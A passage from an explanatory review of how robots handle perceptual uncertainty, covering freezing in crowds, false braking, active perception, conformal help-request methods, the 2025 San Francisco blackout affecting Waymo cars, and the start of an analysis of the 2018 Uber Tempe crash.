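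Much of that gain came with large detours. A second version that kept closer to the path had an average path error 63% lower than the first. Both versions depend more on perception than the standard rule, because they need the person's acceleration as well as the person's position. Parma and colleagues use a fixed 25-centimetre allowance to cover errors in the predicted movement, so the advantage would shrink if worse sensors required a larger allowance.

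The loss can be much smaller when people come near the robot less often or the stop zone adapts to speed. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), each part of a factory robot had its own stop zone, which grew and shrank with the robot's speed. These zones added 11% to production time compared with never intervening.

#### The freezing robot

In a crowd, a cautious robot may not move at all. Suppose a person 0.6 metres wide walks towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. The standard deviation of the person's predicted sideways position grows by 0.3 metres per second, so it reaches 0.6 metres for a prediction 2 seconds ahead. A planner that keeps two standard deviations clear on each side then treats the person as a block 0.6 + 4 × 0.6 = 3 metres wide, which fills the corridor, and the robot stops.

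Trautman and Krause named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). More accurate predictions would help in the corridor, but Trautman and Krause argue that they wouldn't be enough in a dense crowd. There may be no gap wide enough for the robot until people step aside, and a planner that predicts each person's path as if the robot weren't there will never predict that they'll do so. The paper's planner therefore predicts the movements of the robot and the people together, including how each makes way for the other.

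Trautman and colleagues later tested this in 488 runs through real crowds. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative one, so the more cautious assumption was less safe in this setting. A cooperative planner still depends on people noticing the robot. Someone looking at a phone may not step aside, and a small child may step the wrong way. A robot that expects people to make way should start slowly and check that they do while it still has room to stop.

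#### Phantom obstacles and disabled safeguards

A car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a collision with the vehicle behind. Even a very low error rate causes many of these false stops. Suppose a car checks ten pictures a second for obstacles and reports an obstacle that isn't there in one picture out of every million. It will brake for nothing about once every 28 hours of driving. If real emergencies occur once every 1,000 hours, there will be about 36 false stops for each real one.

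In 2022, US regulators opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Requiring three detections in a row before braking would remove isolated false detections, but it would delay braking by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed (30 m/s) travels 6 metres. It also wouldn't remove persistent false detections, such as a shadow that looks like an obstacle in every picture.

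People may respond to frequent false alarms by switching the safeguard off. A 2006 survey by Germany's accident insurers estimated that workers had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 adds reasonably foreseeable misuse to the risk assessment, and bypassing a sensor that keeps stopping the line seems easy to foresee. A safeguard that would prevent 90% of injuries and stays on is much better than one that would prevent 99% but is off half the time, since the second prevents only about half of them.

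#### Caution scaled to reversibility

A robot can reduce these losses by being most careful about actions it can't undo. A car that is unsure about an object ahead can ease off the accelerator at once, because it can speed up again if the object turns out to be a shadow. It can require stronger evidence before braking hard, though. A robot can move its hand towards a glass at normal speed while still unsure of the material, then slow down for the last few centimetres before contact. This applies the comparison of expected losses to each stage of a movement.

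For this to work, the robot has to predict what each action will do. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversibility among five constraints that separate physical tasks from computer tasks, but finds that only 5 of 64 benchmarks explicitly test whether a system can predict the effects of its actions. Waiting can be irreversible too, for example when a pan is about to boil over.

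Perceptual uncertainty also affects whether a robot can treat an action as reversible. A robot that nudges a glass 2 centimetres to the side can usually nudge it back, but if the glass is within 2 centimetres of the table's edge, it could fall. The robot may be unsure how far the glass is from the edge, and therefore whether it could undo the nudge.

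## When should a robot look again before acting?

A robot that can't tell how far a glass is from the edge of a table can often find out by moving its camera. Roboticists call this active perception. *Active Perception* (Bajcsy, 1988) objected that machine perception mostly analysed passively sampled data, whereas people turn their heads, refocus and change position: "We do not just see, we look." *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics* (Bajcsy, 1989) adds that an ordinary camera is enough if the robot controls it according to its current interpretation of the scene. Models of the sensors' errors then help the robot decide whether it needs more data and has the resources to collect them.

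In *Revisiting Active Perception*, Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016) define an active perceiver as an agent that knows why it wants to sense, and then chooses what to perceive and how, when and where to do it. They exclude routines fixed in advance, so a robot that circles the table before every grasp doesn't qualify, even though its camera moves. They give the example of a filter that recognises knives with 90% success. That may be fine for searching a photo collection, but a robot that relied on it would act on the wrong object one time in ten. They suggest using the filter to pick out places to examine more closely.

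### Choosing the next view

The classical method is next-best-view planning. The robot holds a belief about the scene, considers several camera positions, and predicts how a picture from each would change the belief. It moves to the best position, updates the belief and repeats. Many planners measure uncertainty by entropy, given here in bits. An even chance between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit. The expected information gain of a view is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the view.

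Suppose a jug and a bread basket stand on a table. There is a 10% chance that a glass is hidden behind the jug (an entropy of 0.47 bits) and a 50% chance that one is hidden behind the basket (1 bit). If one camera position shows exactly what is behind the jug and another shows exactly what is behind the basket, the information gain from each equals the entropy it removes, so the planner looks behind the basket, where the gain is larger.

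A less reliable view provides less information. If the view behind the jug is right only 90% of the time, the robot has an 82% chance of ending up with a 1.2% probability of a glass (0.10 bits of uncertainty) and an 18% chance of ending up with a 50% probability (1 bit). The average remaining uncertainty is 0.26 bits, so the information gain falls to 0.21 bits.

According to *The Surface Edge Explorer (SEE)* (2022), almost every approach also accounts for the travel needed to reach a view. *Semantics-Aware Next-best-view Planning for Efficient Search and Detection of Task-relevant Plant Parts* (2023) multiplies the gain by e^(−d), where d is the distance to the new viewpoint. With the reliable views, if the basket view is 0.5 away and the jug view 0.1, the scores are 0.61 and 0.42, so the basket view still scores higher. This score is never negative, so it can be used to rank views but can't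 be used to decide when another look is no longer worthwhile.

Now suppose the robot's task is to push the jug back. Breaking a hidden glass costs 20, lifting the jug to a clear spot instead costs 1 in lost time, and a look costs 0.2. Without looking, the robot should lift the jug. The expected costs are

no look: 1

look behind the jug: 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3

look behind the basket: 0.2 + 1 = 1.2

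The robot should look behind the jug, although that view provides less than half as much information as the view behind the basket. If the task were to push the basket, looking behind it would reduce the expected loss from 1 to 0.7, and the robot would choose that view whether it was minimising entropy or expected loss.

The task costs also determine whether the robot should look at all. With these numbers, a perfectly reliable look behind the jug is worthwhile if the chance of a hidden glass is between about 1% and 80%. Below that range the robot should just push the jug, and above it the robot should just lift the jug. This calculation applies the value of information to a choice of viewpoint.

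Planners can still use entropy while accounting for the task. *Multi-View Picking* (2018) selects views by the entropy of the estimated grasp quality. It ignores the entropy of the grasp angle, which can be high simply because every angle works, as with a small ball. *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026) weights the entropy of each map cell by its relevance to the planned movement. In the example, that would give the space behind the jug more weight than the space behind the basket.

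### Generating the view together with the action

These planners need a belief, which most VLAs don't provide explicitly. Recent systems therefore learn where to look as part of learning to act. *Learning to See While Learning to Act* (Wang, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes See2Act, a policy that controls an arm with a camera on its wrist. It starts with an overview of the scene and a random estimate of where the hand should go. At each step, the camera moves part of the way towards a close-up of the estimated target and takes a new picture, which the network uses to improve the estimate. Because the estimate determines the camera position, nobody has to label good viewpoints for training.

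Wang, Saxena and colleagues tested See2Act on four simulated tasks that involved putting a red block into a green bowl. In three of them, the block was hidden from the front. The table shows success rates over 50 trials per task.

| Method | Nothing hidden | Block in a bin | Block and bowl on a shelf | Block in one of three bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed view | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four fixed views | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
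| Best of ten preset views | 54% | 22% | 2% | 64% |
| Zooming without turning | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Planner seeking views where predicted actions agree | 14% | 22% | 30% | 24% |
| Planner maximising information gain | 12% | 18% | 30% | 26% |
| See2Act | 96% | 96% | 72% | 100% |

The policies with fixed views also scored zero when nothing was hidden, so they evidently hadn't learned the basic task from 100 demonstrations. The zooming policy is a better comparison because it did well when everything was visible and almost always failed when it needed to look from another direction.

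The table's poor results for planners driven by uncertainty are also weak evidence against them, because the policy attached to them succeeded in only 8% to 24% of trials even from the ideal final viewpoint. Putting the planners' rules inside See2Act's loop reduced success by up to 84 percentage points, but See2Act had trained on a different sequence of views, so unfamiliar pictures may explain part of the drop.

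On a real arm, See2Act succeeded in 95% of trials on each of two tasks after training on 50 simulated demonstrations per task. A policy with fixed views succeeded in 25% and 50%, even after training on 300,000 simulated layouts. The real-arm results include only trials in which the motion planner found a workable path.

See2Act takes a new picture at every step, whether or not it needs one, rather than looking again in response to measured uncertainty. It can still change its search based on what it finds. In the task with three bins, the camera sometimes turned abruptly to another bin after the first proved empty. For that task, the system ran the process ten times and kept the run with the steadiest camera movement, a rough measure of confidence. If each run used the usual 20 views, that was up to 200 views, compared with 20 for the planners.

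### Learning looks from people

People move their heads when they search for something, so recordings from head-mounted cameras contain many examples of looking. In *Act, Sense, Act*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on 22 hours of such recordings and then on about 0.9 hours of robot demonstrations for each of five tasks. In one task, a wheeled humanoid had to turn its head to find a croissant that could be on either side of the table. In another, it had to drive around to find a bin for two cans.

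It completed 83% of attempts, with 30 attempts per task, compared with 16% for π0.5. With four times as much robot data, adding the human recordings raised success from 43% to 87%.

The team collected the robot demonstrations in a way that largely avoids the problem with the two drawers, where a demonstrator who knew the answer never showed the robot how to look. Someone arranged the scene while the operator couldn't see it, so the operator had to search using the robot's own camera. For some tasks the operators also followed a set routine, such as always turning clockwise to find the bin.

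The network has an extra output that estimates whether the robot has found enough information to move on, for example from searching for an object to fetching it. This output can end a search but doesn't start one, since the robot starts with an instruction to search. In a ten-minute test, the robot kept scanning while the croissant was missing, fixed its gaze on the croissant when it reappeared, and began scanning again when someone took it away. The robot therefore scanned or stopped depending on whether the target was in view. This is a simple form of doubt, but Li, Qiao and colleagues report no measure of how uncertain the robot was.

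*ActiveScale* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, over 1,000 hours of human and robot recordings. The robot has two arms for handling objects and a third that carries a camera. During demonstrations, the camera arm copies the operator's head movements. The model is based on π0.5, but it also takes input from earlier frames and is trained to estimate where the camera was in each one.

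The team tested ActiveScale on five tasks, including taking a bottle out of a backpack and fetching an object from under a table, with 20 attempts each. Average success was 70%, compared with 30% for π0.5 trained on the same task demonstrations. Adding only earlier frames had mixed results and made the backpack task worse. Adding the camera estimates too improved all five tasks compared with earlier frames alone, probably because an earlier frame is hard to use without knowing where the camera was. ActiveScale has no uncertainty signal and generates both camera and arm movements by imitation.

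### Letting doubt change attention

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, use the policy's own uncertainty to change how it processes a picture, without moving the camera. For each action token, they calculate

u = KL(p ‖ certain) − KL(p ‖ uniform)

where p is the model's distribution over the possible tokens, "certain" puts nearly all the probability on the model's first choice, and "uniform" spreads it evenly. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from each. If the average of u rises above its recent level, the image encoder spreads its attention more widely at the next step. If it falls, attention narrows. A high u also makes the choice of movement more random.

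Choi and colleagues present u as capturing both the model's commitment to its first choice and the spread of its whole distribution. But the formula simplifies to

u = (1 − m) log[(V − 1) / (Vε)] − m log[V(1 − ε)]

where m is the probability of the first choice, V is the number of tokens, and ε is the small probability that "certain" leaves for the rest. The score depends only on m, so it contains no more information than the token probability itself. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the method succeeded in 63.3% of attempts using u and 56.0% using the token probability directly. The difference must come from how u rescales the probability.

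The method still improved results without further training. OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-10 was 52.7% without it, 56.0% with only the change in attention, 58.0% with only the change in movement choice, and 63.3% with both. On a real arm, with 24 attempts per task, success on unfamiliar objects rose from 23% to 40% for OpenVLA and from 44% to 56% for π0-FAST. When LIBERO-PRO swapped the objects' positions, OpenVLA still never succeeded, and π0-FAST improved only from 2.2% to 3.4%.

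SCALE therefore changes perception in response to measured doubt, but widening attention can't reveal a tumbler that the camera hasn't captured. It also responds by choosing movements more randomly, which can help a robot get past an obstacle but seems a poor way to handle doubt about a fragile glass.

### Why the trigger matters in unfamiliar scenes

A robot that has learned to check behind a jug may do so every time, even if the jug is transparent. It may also fail to check behind a cereal box, because no demonstrator needed to. Both *Act, Sense, Act* and *ActiveScale* trained robots on demonstrations of the same tasks they were tested on, so the success rates don't show how the robots would handle a new kind of hiding place. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Active Visual Perception*, warn that task success alone can't establish that choosing views helped. In the croissant task, for example,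 π0.5 had a fairly short average search time, which Li, Qiao and colleagues attribute to random movement.

A robot that looks because it lacks a particular piece of information could, in principle, respond to any obstruction. Liu and Yang (2026) tested something close to this on a real arm in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*. A commercial VLM, Qwen3.7-Plus, used the instruction and the pictures so far to choose whether to take another view, ask the user or select an object. If a label was unreadable, for instance, the model could move the camera before selecting an object.

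In the test, each of four methods had one trial in each of nine scenes. The method that could look again found the right object in all nine. The two methods that could only ask questions each found it in seven, and failed in the two where the object was outside the first picture. The method that selected an object without looking again or asking often chose the wrong one.

This is the clearest case here of missing evidence triggering a look, but the VLM makes that judgement without giving a probability. Nine trials are also too few to estimate how often it would look unnecessarily or fail to look when it should. Failing to look is the bigger worry, because smaller VLMs confidently give wrong counts.

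A designer could also have one component decide what the robot needs to see and another choose the view. In *I-Perceive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that receives images of a room and a written request, then outputs a camera position that should satisfy the request. A monitor that detected uncertainty about the space behind the jug could send the model a request to view that space. The monitor would have to identify what is unclear, which a general failure score doesn't do.

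### Moving things in order to see

Sometimes no camera position gives a robot enough information. Bajcsy argued in 1989 that vision alone generally can't determine whether two touching objects are separate, unless the robot already knows a lot about them. Her group's robot therefore pushed, pulled or removed objects in a heap and used what it saw to choose the next action. This approach is now called interactive perception. *Map Space Belief Prediction for Manipulation-Enhanced Mapping* (2025) adds such actions to next-best-view planning, so the planner can choose between moving the camera and moving an object.

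In one task in *Act, Sense, Act*, the robot had to find a small cylinder under one of two upside-down bowls and move it to a goal. The version trained on the most data succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 for π0.5 and 5 for an ordinary diffusion policy. The operators who demonstrated the task had always lifted the right-hand bowl first, and the other only if the first was empty. Because the robot could succeed by copying this routine, the experiment shows that it can use what it finds but doesn't show whether it can judge when looking is worthwhile.

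Moving an object to see behind it also carries risks that moving a camera usually doesn't. In the earlier example, pushing the jug to check for a glass behind it could break the glass. A robot should normally try a safe camera movement first. If it has to touch something, it should choose a contact that it can stop or undo.

### When a better view makes the robot worse

A new view can make a policy perform worse. In *Look Before You Act* (October 2026), Geng, Liu and colleagues added a separate module that moves the wrist camera to a more informative position before a VLA takes over. Without further training, the VLA succeeded much less often. Moving the wrist changes both the image and the arm's position, and the VLA had not been trained to start from there.

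Their solution, ActiveAlign, creates training examples that begin where the looking module stops. In simulation, it resets a recorded scene, moves the camera, and finds a nearby arm position in the early part of the demonstration. It then moves the arm there and replays the rest. Only replays that complete the task become training data, and 1,736 of 2,000 attempts succeeded.

The table shows π0.5's average success on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 attempts per task. In the lower rows, the arm's starting position was randomly shifted from its usual one. The first column gives the standard deviation of this shift.

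| Displacement of the start (metres and radians) | No added look | Look added | Look added, with aligned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 48.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.02 | 85.2% | 38.2% | 90.4% |
| 0.05 | 70.4% | 23.1% | 83.0% |
| 0.10 | 46.3% | 11.5% | 72.7% |

Even the aligned look did not help from the usual starting position, but its advantage grew as the displacement increased. The extra movement may have helped by bringing the arm back to a familiar position, but a control experiment on one group of tasks suggests that the camera view also mattered. With arm positions matched, success was 78.2% with the informative view and 54.6% with the default view.

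The tests with hidden objects are more relevant to uncertainty. On a real arm, with an apple that was partly or severely hidden, π0.5 succeeded in 35 of 90 attempts without the look, 17 with the look alone and 83 with aligned training. The robot looked once before every attempt, whether or not it needed to, and didn't look again if something later moved in front of the target.

A monitor may correctly detect that a VLA's current view is inadequate and trigger another look, yet the robot may do worse after getting a better view. Designers should therefore train the policy to continue from the positions the robot reaches after looking, and also from its normal starting positions if it will sometimes skip the look.

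### Time and repeated mistakes

Looking can take a lot of time. See2Act takes a picture at every step, so if each camera movement and picture took half a second, 20 views would add 10 seconds before the hand moved to its target. Searches in *Act, Sense, Act* averaged 98 seconds, with each failed search counted as 1,000 seconds. A robot can avoid much of this delay by looking only when it expects a look to save more time than it takes, but it needs accurate enough probabilities to judge that.

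Looking again also helps only if the robot can avoid repeating its earlier mistake. Suppose each look identifies a tumbler's material correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of three looks is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the model makes the same mistake from every angle, as some VLMs do with distances, the majority is still wrong in 10% of cases, and the three matching answers make the wrong one seem more certain. A different kind of evidence would be more useful than a fourth picture. For example, the robot could close its gripper slowly and weigh the tumbler, because the tumbler's weight doesn't depend on its appearance.

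## When should a robot ask a person?

A person can settle some doubts that another picture can't, such as which of two bowls they meant. But questions take up the person's time, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced such a rule, KnowNo, for robots whose next step is chosen by a language model. It works as follows:

1. The language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps.
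2. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
3. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, which gives a probability for each letter. The probability of a whole written step would be a worse score, because it depends heavily on the step's length.
4. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold set by conformal prediction.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose.

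The threshold comes from past scenarios in which someone has marked the right option. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option. With 99 scenarios and an 85% target, the system takes the 85th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. The table applies this threshold to two instructions, with made-up probabilities.

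| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Plastic bowl in the sink | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Metal bowl in the sink | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Not listed | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Two options pass with the vague instruction, so the robot asks which bowl to use. Only one passes with the clear instruction, so the robot acts.

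The options kept are guaranteed to include the right one in at least 85% of new scenarios of the same kind. If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses the right plan at least that often. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each scenario by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

The guarantee doesn't limit the number of questions. In one test, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which appeared in the planner's input. With a 75% target, the robot chose the right plan in 76% of 50 trials, compared with 41% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. The robot also asks more often when its language model is weaker. In a set of kitchen scenarios, KnowNo reached its target with both GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2L, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios with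 GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM-2L.

KnowNo also assumes that the scene description is correct, which Ren and colleagues list as its main limitation. Suppose the detector misses the plastic bowl and labels the metal one "plastic". The language model receives a description with a single plastic bowl and assigns 0.95 to putting it in the microwave. Only that option passes the threshold, so the robot microwaves the metal bowl without asking. A designer could include such errors in the calibration scenarios, but this would probably lower the threshold, so the robot would ask more often even when the detector was right.

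### Doubt about the task and doubt about the movement

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. In the kitchen tests, a real robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) therefore has the robot choose among movements that its policy proposes.

The policy generates ten possible movements. A world model, which is a network that predicts future camera images, shows where each would lead, and a VLM describes each predicted outcome in a sentence. The VLM then scores how well each description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction again sets the threshold, and the response depends on what passes it:

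- If only one movement passes, the robot carries it out.
- If several options pass, the instruction is probably ambiguous, and the robot asks a question such as which bin to use.
- If only "none of the above" passes, the policy probably can't do the task. A person takes over the arm, and the recorded corrections later train a small additional network.

VLMs tend to be overconfident when scoring a robot's options. Suppose a user asks a robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements lead to the right-hand hole. A VLM that scores the options directly strongly favours the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues instead have the VLM list the instruction's possible meanings, assign each a probability, and score the options separately for each. If the VLM assigns a 15% chance that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" gets about 15%, because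 no proposed movement reaches the left-hand hole.

The table shows success rates over 20 trials, so each trial accounts for 5 percentage points. The cup and block tasks used a real arm, and the nut task was simulated.

| Task and instruction | Policy alone | VLM chooses, never asks | VLM chooses or asks | After training on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, clear | 35% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
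| Cup, ambiguous | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Block, clear | 30% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Block, ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Nut, clear | 45% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Nut, ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 55% | 65% |

Questions helped mostly when instructions were ambiguous. The method also needed less human effort than the alternatives. In the cup task, a person intervened in 6% of time steps, compared with 10% when someone watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement among several policies triggered requests for help. But each question counts as one time step no matter how long the person takes to answer, so the 6% figure understates the effort involved.

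The method separates uncertainty about the task from uncertainty about the movement, but it does not handle uncertainty about the scene. Yuan and colleagues assume that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct. If the cameras miss a glass behind a jug, the predictions will probably omit it, and the robot may push the jug without asking. Yuan and colleagues used a diffusion policy rather than a VLA, but they expect the method to work with any policy that can propose varied movements.

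### Help triggers for a VLA

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) adds a help trigger to π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model (VLA). For each action token, it calculates the entropy, the negative log probability of the chosen token, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A small network takes these four numbers for all the tokens, in order, and determines whether the robot should request help before it executes the next action chunk.

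One version learned from an expert's judgement of every step (one action chunk), and another learned only from whether each attempt succeeded. In familiar settings, the version trained on step labels detected 78% of the steps at which the expert thought the robot needed help, while the version trained on outcomes detected 18%. The table compares when and how often these two versions and a conformal threshold on entropy triggered requests for help.

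| Trigger | Step of the first request in failed attempts | Requests per successful attempt | Requests per failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on step labels | 5.6 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Trained on outcomes | 7.9 | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| Entropy threshold | 6.9 | 0.46 | 1.7 |

If 80 of 100 attempts succeed, the version trained on step labels makes about 57 requests during those successes, compared with 10 for the version trained on outcomes. But in the attempts that fail, it asks for help about two steps earlier. Whether this justifies the extra requests depends on what can go wrong in those two steps. Karli and colleagues compare the triggers with labels and outcomes, so the results don't show how often a person's help would have rescued the attempt.

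### What makes a question useful

A useful request for help identifies the fact in doubt, which a robot can't do from a general failure score. A person can answer "Which bin should I use?" with one word, but an INSIGHT trigger doesn't identify the problem, so the person has to inspect the scene, work out what is wrong and perhaps take over the arm.

The best time to ask is usually before the robot touches the object. With an empty gripper, it can wait safely or do another task, such as clearing plates, until the person is free. Waiting is harder once it has lifted a pan of hot oil. But if the robot asks too early, it might bother the person with a question that the next camera view would have answered.

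The answer also has to be useful enough to justify the interruption. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of glass, even a perfect answer would save the robot less than a second. That doesn't justify interrupting someone for ten seconds, so the robot should grip slowly instead. Asking makes more sense when every cautious option has serious drawbacks, or when only the person knows the answer.

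There is little evidence on how people react when robots ask too often or at bad moments. Ren and colleagues assumed people always answer faithfully, Yuan and colleagues counted interventions, and Karli and colleagues counted triggers. None measured annoyance, or whether answers got worse as requests became more frequent. People might start approving a robot's requests without checking, just as they may switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them.

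Robotaxi companies employ people to answer such requests. Waymo, for example, says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) that it judges its remote assistants on correctness and handling time, assesses them for cognitive overload, and encourages them to log out when tired. The letter gives no error rate.

#### When the person is wrong

A person can give a wrong answer even when a robot asks a clear question at a good moment. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, the car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still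 out. There was no crash, but the car should have stayed stopped.

A robot should treat an answer as evidence that could be wrong, just like a camera reading. Suppose a car gives a 90% probability that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability is still

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

That is far too high to drive past a bus full of children. Waymo says its cars can reject advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Markey's office, argues that this incident casts doubt on such assurances. All seven companies the office questioned refused to say how often their remote staff help.

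### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

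According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's regulator, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The cars wait for an answer before they continue, so some stayed at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

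The filing reports 829 Waymo cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these stops happened away from dark signals, because of ordinary congestion or other drivers. In more than 96% of cases the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. This is consistent with the count of at least 63 retrievals from the local transportation authority, SFCTA. However, SFCTA seems to have counted stops as cars in its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

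The city reports more serious consequences than Waymo does. The filing mentions two cases in which first responders had to move a car. SFCTA says at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that the mayor phoned the company and asked it to remove its cars, which may be why they left the streets.

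Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, called the event an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025), not a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, although the cars were designed to wait for an answer in a traffic lane. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale.

#### Why the requests piled up

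An example with invented numbers shows how a cautious rule can work for years and then fail in an hour. Suppose 1,000 cars each meet a dark signal every two minutes, 5% of these encounters lead to a request, and an operator needs 30 seconds to answer. The load is

1,000 / 2 × 0.05 = 25 requests per minute

25 × 0.5 = 12.5 operators

so the company needs at least 13. If each car meets only one dark signal in ten hours, a request arrives every 12 minutes and a single operator is busy 4% of the time. The cars are equally cautious in both cases, but the blackout multiplies the requests by 300.

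Thirteen operators would barely cope, because requests sometimes bunch together. If requests arrive at random and answers take about 30 seconds on average but vary widely, cars wait an average of about 50 seconds for a free operator. Adding three more operators cuts the average wait to about 2 seconds.

Now suppose only five operators are on duty. They can answer 10 requests a minute, so the queue at first grows by 15 a minute, and each request in it comes from a stopped car. After ten minutes, about 130 cars are waiting. The queue eventually levels off, but only because stopped cars don't meet new signals. By then, 600 of the 1,000 cars are stopped, and each waits about an hour for an answer.

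The actual numbers of requests and operators that night aren't public. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough staff. Projections based on this data should work well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, but they can badly underestimate demand when one event makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once. A fleet of home robots could have the same problem if a software update made them all unsure about wine glasses just before dinner.

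Asking a person also becomes less worthwhile as the queue for answers grows. At a dark traffic signal, a confirmation may be worth a five-second wait, but hardly an hour in the middle of an intersection. A car that weighed the benefit of an answer against the current waiting time would stop asking once the queue got long. It could then treat the signal as a four-way stop if it was confident enough, or pull over before reaching the intersection if it wasn't.

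The order in which operators answer requests also matters. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have to release certain cars first. He suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause worse delays than a staff shortage alone would. He adds that if a power cut takes down the wireless network, no number of operators can help.

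#### What Waymo changed

According to Waymo's filing, a sudden rise in requests about dead signals now alerts its staff so they can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there more context and reduces requests. This is sensible when the same uncertainty affects many cars, because one answer can serve the whole fleet. In the example above, if the share of encounters that lead to a request fell from 5% to 0.5%, the minimum number of operators would fall from 13 to 2. But marking a region incorrectly could mislead every car there.

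At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising urgent problems. SFCTA reports that the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each operator covers, or when it would increase capacity.

A company can also reduce demand for remote help. Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, says in its letter to Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. A company has to do this quickly, since the queue in the example reached 130 cars in ten minutes. It also has to get cars off the road safely, because refusing new bookings doesn't move a car that has already stopped at an intersection.

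A car can know that the power is out and still be uncertain at an intersection. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 partly because its cars had trouble with manually controlled intersections. Other shared conditions can still stop several cars at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in the same month after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm.

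## What do accidents show about uncertainty and action?

Accident investigators seldom ask whether a robot's perception was uncertain, but their reports often contain enough detail to work it out. It is useful to establish what was uncertain, whether the system represented that uncertainty, whether the uncertainty changed the robot's motion, and how much of this the investigators confirmed. Most cases involve cars, because crashes on public roads have to be reported and regulators publish some of what they learn.

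### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave its logs to the NTSB, whose report lists how the system labelled the woman and where it expected her to go. The label "other" means an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
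| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
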